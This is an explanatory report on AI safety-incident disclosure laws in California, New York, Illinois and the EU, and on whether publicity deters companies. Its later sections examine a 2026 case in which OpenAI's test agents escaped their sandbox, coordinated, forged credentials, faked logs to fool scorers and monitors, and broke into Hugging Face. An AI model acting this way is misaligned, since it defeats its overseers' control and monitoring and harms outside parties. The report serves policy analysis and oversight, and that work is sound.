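# Making AI developers disclose safety incidents and financial trouble, and whether publicity changes what companies do

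## What is an AI developer asked to disclose, to whom, and what is it meant to achieve?

Disclosure rules for AI developers, some enacted and some only proposed, require the companies building the most capable AI systems to tell someone outside the company when things go wrong. Most cover safety failures, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Others cover financial trouble, because customers and governments may want to know before one of these companies runs out of money. California, New York and the European Union have passed safety-reporting rules, but the United States has no federal equivalent. American law does not broadly require developers to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to a September 2026 explainer on CNA.

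One reason for such rules is that governments cannot manage risks they don't know about. The other is the theory that companies will try harder to avoid failures if they expect them to become public and hurt their reputations. Governments have relied on versions of that theory for over a century. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) traces compulsory disclosure as an American policy tool back at least to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 and the securities laws of 1933 and 1934.

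### The basic terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Because "most capable" is imprecise, laws tend to set a threshold based on computing power. California's SB 53 (reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and adds heavier duties once the company's annual revenue passes $500 million.

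*Safety incident* has no agreed definition. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define it broadly as an event that caused real-world harm, or could have caused it but did not. The second kind is called a *near miss*. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes an incident in which an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself, such as clicking, buying or running code) bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check the price. If the payment had failed because the user's card had expired, this would have been a near miss, because the agent would have made the same mistake but nobody would have lost anything.

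Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the EU's AI Act and the OECD, an intergovernmental body, mostly require the harm to have happened. They also note that mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. A *critical safety incident* is a much narrower legal category, which triggers a reporting duty in California and in the states that copied its law.

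A company is in *financial distress* when it may be unable to pay its debts or meet its commitments as they fall due. For example, a developer might sign a five-year contract to rent computing power, counting on new investors to cover the payments. If the investors back out in February and the next payment is due in March, the company is in financial distress, even if its models work well.

### What the developer sees and outsiders do not

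A developer monitors its models during training, tests them, and often has its own staff use them before any customer has access. Outsiders mostly see the finished product. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that once a company releases a model, information about it gets out whether or not the company wants it to, because users complain, researchers probe the model, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. A model that only employees use gets none of this scrutiny, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

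Companies also tend to run internal models with fewer restrictions. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that, unlike customers' chatbots, can read private code or launch training runs. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers' internal models to be more capable than their public ones in most cases. The agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 ran partly on a model that OpenAI had not released, which fits that expectation. The public usually gets an account of a released model's abilities at launch or shortly afterwards, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that it is unclear from outside whether companies assess their internal models in the same way.

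The gap is narrower in other dangerous industries. Kwon and Casper compare AI developers with nuclear plants, where American regulators keep inspectors on site, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols to the regulator before they begin testing.

### Who gets told

"Disclosure" can mean telling any of several audiences, and telling one of them often leaves the others in the dark.

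The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as a formal, one-way notification from a company to a government body, triggered by a specific event. Such a notification is usually a *confidential report*, meaning that the authority keeps it from the public. *Publication* means releasing the information to everyone with the company's name attached. Under California's law, incident reports are exempt from the state's public records act, and the yearly summary that officials must prepare for the legislature and the governor contains only anonymised, aggregated information. A company could therefore comply fully for years without any customer learning that it had filed a report. Arnold and Llerena also worry that reports could sit inside a state agency with limited authority and never reach the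 federal officials who deal with national security.

Some disclosures go to other developers. In March 2025, member firms of the Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are taking part in the pilot. The Forum wants this exchange kept separate from official reporting. It argues that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. Its members have an interest in that conclusion because any broader duty would fall on them, but the incentive it describes is real.

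Securities law requires companies with publicly traded shares to tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A frightening failure that costs the company little may not qualify. If an incident exposes certain kinds of personal data, state laws require a notice to the people affected, but they may learn nothing about the AI system that leaked it.

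Some researchers propose giving different information to different recipients. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only governments receive details of training runs, because these are commercially sensitive. Information about incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute information themselves. The proposal does not list the general public as a recipient. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries separately on the existence of an official channel, the coverage of near misses, and arrangements for passing information on or notifying the public, so a country can have one without the others.

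### Learning, warning and deterring

The right audience depends on what the disclosure is for, and people who favour "transparency" often have different purposes in mind.

Learning from failures requires candour and a lot of detail. Engineers at other companies want to know which safeguard failed and why, but have little need to know who was responsible. They can learn as much from near misses as from disasters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of safety incidents. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator, so pilots can describe their mistakes to an agency that has no power to discipline them.

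A disclosure meant as a warning has to reach the people at risk quickly. If an AI agent discovers a security flaw in widely used software, every firm running that software needs to hear within days, and a full account of the causes can wait. Arnold and Llerena argue for this reason that governments should have the power to pass information to the public and to vulnerable companies. News of a developer's financial distress can also serve as a warning, since a hospital that depends on that developer's model could use the time to find another supplier.

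Disclosure can deter misconduct through reputation only if it names the company. Customers need to know which company to avoid, and they need to compare companies to choose a safer one. But a reporting system meant for learning from incidents works best when it leaves names out.

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries and found that few combine learning with accountability, because the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. Few companies will voluntarily report incidents to an agency that can fine them. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) had already treated holding hospitals to account and learning from their errors as separate functions. Wei and Heim suggest that policymakers may need several systems, each with one goal. One compromise is to publish the bare facts with the company's name and keep the technical detail confidential.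 That probably helps, but the person writing the report still knows that part of it will be published.

### The steps between an incident and a change in conduct

Reputation deters a company only if several things happen in sequence. Somebody has to detect the event, the company has to report it truthfully, and somebody has to publish the report. Then a party the company depends on, such as a big customer, a lender or an engineer weighing a job offer, has to notice the report and respond by leaving or demanding something better. Finally, the company has to change its conduct in response. Weil and colleagues call the later part of this sequence the "action cycle", in which people must see new information, understand it and use it in their choices, and companies must notice those choices and react as the policy intended.

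Disclosure can fail at every step. Incidents are hard to detect, even for the company itself. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of them. It is also hard to check whether companies report truthfully, and Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in either California's law or New York's. Readers may not understand a technical notice, or may have no alternative to switch to. Finally, companies sometimes improve the measured number without fixing the underlying problem.

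An invented example shows how quickly the effect shrinks. It starts with 100 incidents, and each step has some chance of happening if the step before it happened.

| Step | Chance | Incidents left out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone detects the incident | 80% | 80 |
| The company reports it truthfully | 70% | 56 |
| Someone publishes it with the company's name | 50% | 28 |
| A party the company depends on notices | 60% | 17 |
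| That party acts on it | 40% | 7 |
| The company changes its conduct | 50% | 3 |

About 3 incidents in 100 lead to a change, even though none of these odds is terrible on its own. With a 90% chance at every step, only 53 would. Under a purely confidential regime, the third number and all those below it are zero. The authority can still learn from the 56 reports it holds and impose fines if the law allows, but customers and lenders have nothing to react to.

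The steps also affect one another, which the table hides. Say customers become twice as likely to act on bad news, 80% instead of 40%. The final figure should double. But the company now has more to lose from an honest report, and if its chance of reporting truthfully halves to 35%, the final figure is back where it started, at about 3. Meanwhile the authority hears of 28 incidents instead of 56. Harsher publicity would then have bought no extra deterrence and cost the regulator half its information. (How strongly real companies react in this way is an empirical question, and the numbers here are made up.)

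However, companies can anticipate a reaction, so publicity that rarely leads anyone to act can still influence them if the possible loss is large enough and managers believe in it. Weil and colleagues describe chemical companies that cut their toxic pollution once they had to disclose it, before the press and the public had responded at all. A company that reasons this way compares the cost of prevention with the loss it expects. In the table, publicity leads somebody to act in 6.7% of incidents. If that reaction would cost the company $500 million, the expected loss per incident is about $34 million. On reputational grounds alone, it is then worth spending $20 million to prevent one incident, but not $50 million.

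### Specific and general deterrence

Publicity can change the behavior of the company it names, which is called *specific deterrence*, and of other companies that want to avoid being named next, which is called *general deterrence*. For example, if a newspaper reports that a developer ignored warnings about an unsafe model, it is specific deterrence when that developer hires more safety staff in response and general deterrence when its rivals check their own files.

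*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers may also adopt better practices because they want to look "best in class", particularly when competitors are publicly showing more responsible ones. This only works if good conduct is visible as well as bad.

An improvement at the named company proves little without a comparison, because a company that has just had its worst year will probably have a better one next year whether or not anybody wrote about it. General deterrence, the effect on companies that were not named, is even harder to observe because it consists of incidents that do not happen. Researchers can look for it by comparing companies that were likely to hear the news with similar companies that were not. That is easier with thousands of factories than with the handful of companies that train frontier models, which all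 hear about each other's failures within hours.

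## Which safety incidents must developers report today?

In the United States, developers have to report very few safety incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and close copies take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. Under all three laws, a failure usually becomes reportable only after somebody has been hurt. The European Union's rules cover more incidents, such as stolen models and damaged property. In all four places, developers report to officials, not to the public.

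### California's four triggers

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained a model above the law's computing threshold, or has begun to. Such a company must report a critical safety incident, which the statute, in AGORA's copy, defines as any of these events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), modifies them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
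2. A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

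A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

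Read literally, the second trigger requires harm on that scale, because a risk of killing more than 50 people has hardly materialised if three people are ill. But a lawyer could argue that smaller harms also count, since the law sets no separate minimum for the resulting harm.

The first and third triggers have no minimum number of victims, so one broken wrist would be enough, but someone has to be hurt. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer has nothing to report. If the thieves use the model nine months later to sabotage a factory and a worker is injured, the theft then becomes reportable, provided the developer finds out and can connect the two events. An agent that escapes and steals $10 million also falls outside these triggers.

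SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly than its reporting rules do. Under the whistleblower definition, the theft of weights also counts if it results in damage to or loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees get special protection, but it does not widen what the company must report.

### Deception outside an evaluation

Only the fourth trigger can cover a near miss, because the others all require harm. Press accounts sometimes omit it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes reportable incidents as only those involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

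Among other conditions, the model has to deceive its own developer, so lying to a customer doesn't count. Only evaluations designed to elicit deception are exempt, presumably because developers would otherwise have to file a report every time such a test got a model to trick its monitors. If a developer is testing whether a model can hack, and the model hides its actions from the monitors, the exception doesn't seem to apply.

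The last condition probably excludes the most incidents. Suppose a company's internal coding agent edits a log so that its supervisors won't notice that it skipped some checks. This is deceptive and subverts monitoring, but it may not demonstrate a materially higher risk of a disaster with more than 50 victims. The law does not define "materially increased", and the developer is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies. A cautious company might report the edited log, but one that preferred to stay silent would have a decent argument for doing so.

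### Deadlines, contents and fines in California

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule is surely narrower than most people would expect. Even when people are in danger, it applies only if the event already qualifies as a critical safety incident. Suppose an escaped model is interfering with a hospital's equipment but has not yet injured a patient. Unless the model also deceived its developer in the way described above, the event may not legally count as an incident, in which case the 24-hour deadline would not apply.

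A report must include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer need not explain the cause, and adding information later is optional. Members of the public can also file reports. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. Large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

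A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as large. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

The state also has to find out that a company failed to report an incident. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that without independent verification, enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. If the chance of discovery were one in five, the expected fine for hiding an incident would be at most $200,000. That is little money for a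 large developer, so the fine is probably a weaker reason to report than the embarrassment of being caught.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both repeat California's four triggers almost word for word. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk "virtually identical". The computing and revenue thresholds are also the same, but New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in that state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities there.

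Popular descriptions of these laws can greatly overstate what developers must report. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorised access to weights and loss of control as reportable events without mentioning that they are reportable only if someone dies or is injured. Capitol News Illinois (2026) describes a duty to report any incident that could cause harm. A reader who relied on either would expect the state to receive many more incident reports than it will.

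The two newer laws, in Illinois and New York, give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. California's period begins when the developer discovers the incident, and a company could try to postpone that start by keeping its investigation open. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In New York, they begin either at that same point or at a formal determination that an incident has occurred, and the law does not specify which applies if the two dates differ.

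New York developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. Illinois developers will report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. In both states the penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation and again applies only to large developers. A company that hid three incidents reportable in all three states could owe $3 million in California and $7 million in each of the other two, or $17 million in total, if each incident counted as one violation.

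Illinois also requires large developers to commission an independent audit every year from 2028. This could help expose failures to report incidents, but only indirectly, because the audit covers compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. However, each company's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the company must follow its framework, so a diligent auditor would have grounds to ask for the incident log.

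### The European Union

The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the American one. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that the AI Act's safety duties apply to every company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The Act classes such models as general-purpose models with *systemic risk*.

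Article 55 of the Act requires their developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

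The property clause has no billion-dollar minimum, so the agent that steals $10 million might well qualify.

The details are in the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they will comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must demonstrate compliance another way. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if no one is hurt.

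The Code also requires much more information. While an incident is unresolved, the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks, and it must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include the root cause, the chain of events and any corrective measures. A Californian filing can consist of a date and a few sentences, so readers may learn little from it.

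The EU AI Act's reporting duty may not cover incidents involving a model that only employees use. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The American laws plainly cover internal use.

The Act allows much larger fines. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Kodama and Chen say enforcement starts in August 2026, a year after signatories were first expected to comply with the Code.

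| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Code since August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same, if the model has a link to New York | Same as California | Developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations and deployed in the EU |
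| Triggers | Weight theft or loss of control with death or injury; materialised catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer outside a test for it | Same as California | Same as California | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or environment; serious infrastructure disruption; serious cybersecurity breach (Code) |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm (Code) |
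| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | European AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, large developers only | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
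| What the public sees of incidents | Anonymised yearly totals, from January 2027 | Anonymised yearly totals, from January 2028 | Anonymised yearly totals, by January 2029 | Article 55 requires no publication |

### What happens to a filed report

California exempts incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and reports from whistleblowers from public-records requests. The legislature said that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The office and the Attorney General may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

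New York's exemption still applies to a report when the office sends it to another agency. Illinois also exempts unredacted audit reports and the auditors' working papers from freedom-of-information requests. In the EU, Article 55 applies the Act's general confidentiality rules to the information that companies submit.

California's emergency office must produce its anonymised yearly summaries from 1 January 2027. SB 53 does not exempt them from public-records requests, so outsiders should be able to obtain them. The Attorney General must produce a similar yearly summary of whistleblower reports. The other states have later deadlines, and an incident in Illinois in January 2027 may not appear in a public total until January 2029.

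The totals may be hard to interpret. If California reports zero incidents, this could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies kept quiet, or that the failures didn't meet the definition. If the state does report incidents, a detailed description could identify the company even without its name, because so few companies train frontier models. Officials who take the confidentiality rules seriously may therefore publish little more than a count.

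Developers do have to publish some safety documents under their own names. In California, a large developer must post its safety framework online and publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model. These documents describe plans and tests, so a company can keep them up to date without disclosing any incidents. In Illinois, companies will also have to publish redacted audit reports.

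New York's office could go further without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets the office make rules and consider additional requirements to report or publish information, expressly including information after a critical safety incident. Whether it will use that power is unclear.

### Older laws that reach AI companies indirectly

Some general American laws can require an AI company to disclose an incident, or punish it for misleading people about one. Securities law does this for publicly traded companies. Data-breach and consumer-protection laws also apply to private companies.

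Every state requires businesses to notify people when an unauthorised person obtains certain unencrypted personal data about them, such as a social security number, or a bank account number together with its password. In California, a business that has to notify more than 500 residents must also send a sample of the notice to the Attorney General, who posts it online with the company's name. The public cannot, however, learn which company reported losing control of a model.

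Breach notification laws cover only a small part of what can go wrong with an AI model, because they apply only when personal data leaks. They also put the duty to notify on the business that holds the data. If a developer's agent breaks into a hospital's computers and copies patient records, the hospital must notify the patients. The developer has no duty to them under these laws, even though its staff may know the most about how the breach happened.

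The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. For instance, if several of a developer's agents had left their test environment, the developer would be taking a legal risk by advertising that they cannot.

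The FTC's power to act against deception does not require anyone to file a report. The FTC has a much weaker case against a company that made no claims about containment than against one that broke a specific promise. Deception law can therefore discourage voluntary statements that outsiders would find useful. SB 53 similarly bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But it also requires large developers to publish some information, so they cannot avoid the rule by publishing nothing.

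### What had changed by December 2026

New York's law changed the most. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, and it would have taken effect after 90 days. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), she signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that brought the law closer to California's, kept the 72-hour deadline, and moved the starting date to 1 January 2027.

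California's reporting rules have not changed. The state passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, described in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, but these concern who may audit AI systems and how. In November, advisers to Governor Gavin Newsom proposed cutting the 15-day deadline to 48 hours and widening the list of reportable incidents, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported. Those recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions, starting by January 2027, but the review covers only which models and developers the law applies to, not what counts as an incident.

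The federal government has tried to displace state laws like these, so far without success. President Trump signed an executive order with that aim about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025), but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. Congress could override one, but Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, counted two failed legislative attempts by April 2026, shortly after the White House published a framework for a third. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets California accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule instead.

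No official summary of incidents seems to have appeared by December 2026, and none was due before January. California was also still working out how to handle the reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, lists how to sort incident information as one of the design choices the state faces. It concludes that the state will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

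## Why did the AI break-ins of 2026 escape mandatory reporting?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. Most of the state's reporting requirements apply only when someone is killed or injured, and nobody had been. The public found out because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and wrote about it. OpenAI admitted its part five days later.

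### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent must break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI (2026) ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

Many of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left each other messages on an internal software service, found a route to the internet, and used leaked passwords and previously unknown security flaws to break into Hugging Face and look for information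 about the test.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research nonprofit METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. The attack didn't raise the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answer, and they wrongly expected OpenAI's scoring program to check how they had obtained it.

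### Who noticed, and who spoke first

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. The company's own documents give most of the dates:

- Late May: an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who led the response in July did not grasp the significance of this.
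- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, and the on-call team advised that they did not have to stop it.
- 5 July: after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the internal service. They took it offline, told its vendor about the flaw the next day, and resumed testing on 7 July.
- 11 to 13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected them and shut them out.
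- 16 July: Hugging Face told the public.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: an alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network started a new investigation.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.

Hugging Face said in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but that it did not know which model was behind the agents. OpenAI said on 21 July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the alert concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI did not at first connect to Hugging Face. The connection emerged when OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them.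 Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, which Willison (2026) calls his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. This detail suggests that OpenAI would have taken longer to recognise its role if Hugging Face had been less alert.

Hugging Face, the victim, had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, before OpenAI knew it was involved. In the week of the announcement, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED's account of the statement names no agency and gives no date for the contact.

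An earlier report might have helped. If the law had required OpenAI to report the compromise it found on 5 July, a 72-hour deadline like the one coming in New York and Illinois would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack was over. An official who had read the report could have asked why OpenAI was testing again within two days, though the report alone wouldn't have stopped the agents.

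### Testing the event against California's triggers

Three of the four triggers in SB 53 are easy to rule out, and LawAI, a legal research institute, ruled them out too.

The triggers for stolen weights and loss of control don't apply because both require that someone be hurt, and nobody was. OpenAI did lose control of its agents for days in the ordinary sense of the words, and the loss-of-control trigger would fit the event almost perfectly without that requirement. The damage was also far below the scale of a catastrophic risk.

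Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

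The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception trigger. If an agent had injured a hospital patient during OpenAI's hacking test, the company would have had to report it. Some coverage wrongly attributes the gap to this exclusion. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running, and Mission Local also describes the reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

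### The argument over deception

The remaining trigger covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and it does not require harm. LawAI thought the break-in might have met one or more parts of this trigger, but an incident has to meet every part to be reportable under it.

There is decent evidence that the agents used deception. METR found that they extensively researched how to fake, edit and delete the records of their own actions. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, they made the record show a different command from the one they had run. The agents also forged administrator credentials for OpenAI's internal service, which looks like a deceptive way around an access control.

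OpenAI could reply that the agents altered the records to get a better mark from an automated scorer, not to hide from staff. All the faked records METR found were small experiments, and METR saw no successful attempt to rewrite a record after the fact. But the scorer belonged to OpenAI, and staff would have to rely on the same records to find out what an agent had done. The statute specifies that the model subverts the monitoring by deception, but not why it does so.

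The exclusion for evaluations is a weaker defence. The task in ExploitGym is to attack a target program, not to deceive OpenAI or attack anyone else. A lawyer might argue that telling a model to hack in a test gives it permission to defeat controls of every kind, but some of the earlier behaviour happened outside any such test. On 8 May, for example, an agent in a training run tried to get around its internet restrictions to finish a spreadsheet.

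The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's own language supports the view that it did, since the company called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" and later a "warning shot" for the world. But the agents were pursuing a narrow goal and did limited damage, far less than a billion dollars. The event may therefore not show that a catastrophe has become materially more likely, even if it shows that one is possible.

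The case for reporting seems reasonable but probably too uncertain to support a fine. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings about the faked records, so his listeners could not consider that evidence. His office may have known more privately, but in its later statement, as Mission Local quotes it, the office treated the event as a cybersecurity matter and didn't discuss deception.

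The triggers are narrow partly because of a political compromise. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is not a neutral source, since he wrote SB 1047 and was running for Congress, but he had also defended SB 53 to KQED in July as a strong law. The same event in January 2027 would raise the same doubts in New York and Illinois.

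### Why European officials got a notification

OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from September 2026 that does not say when. It isn't obvious that the AI Act itself required this. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* goes through the Act's definition of a serious incident and finds that the break-in fits badly. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing on the public record points to a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. (On that reading, an agent that stole $10 million might not trigger the property clause either.)

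The EU's Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, is a more likely basis for the notification. OpenAI recognised its role on 20 July, so the deadline counted from that date would have been 25 July. LawAI adds that the European Commission has recognised the mismatch between the Act's definition and the most capable models, and addresses it in guidelines. It probably also helped that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, because the Act may not cover a model that only employees use.

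So an event at a Californian company was reported to a European authority, while Californian officials say their own law did not cover it. But the public learned nothing from the notification. GovAI also points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

### What the outside investigators could examine

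OpenAI voluntarily invited METR and Redwood Research. Three researchers spent six days at its offices between 29 July and 16 August. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

They agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. Everything else was out of scope, including:

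- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the agents had compromised its systems
- how well OpenAI investigated the incident and planned to fix the problems
- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, and how it arose in training.

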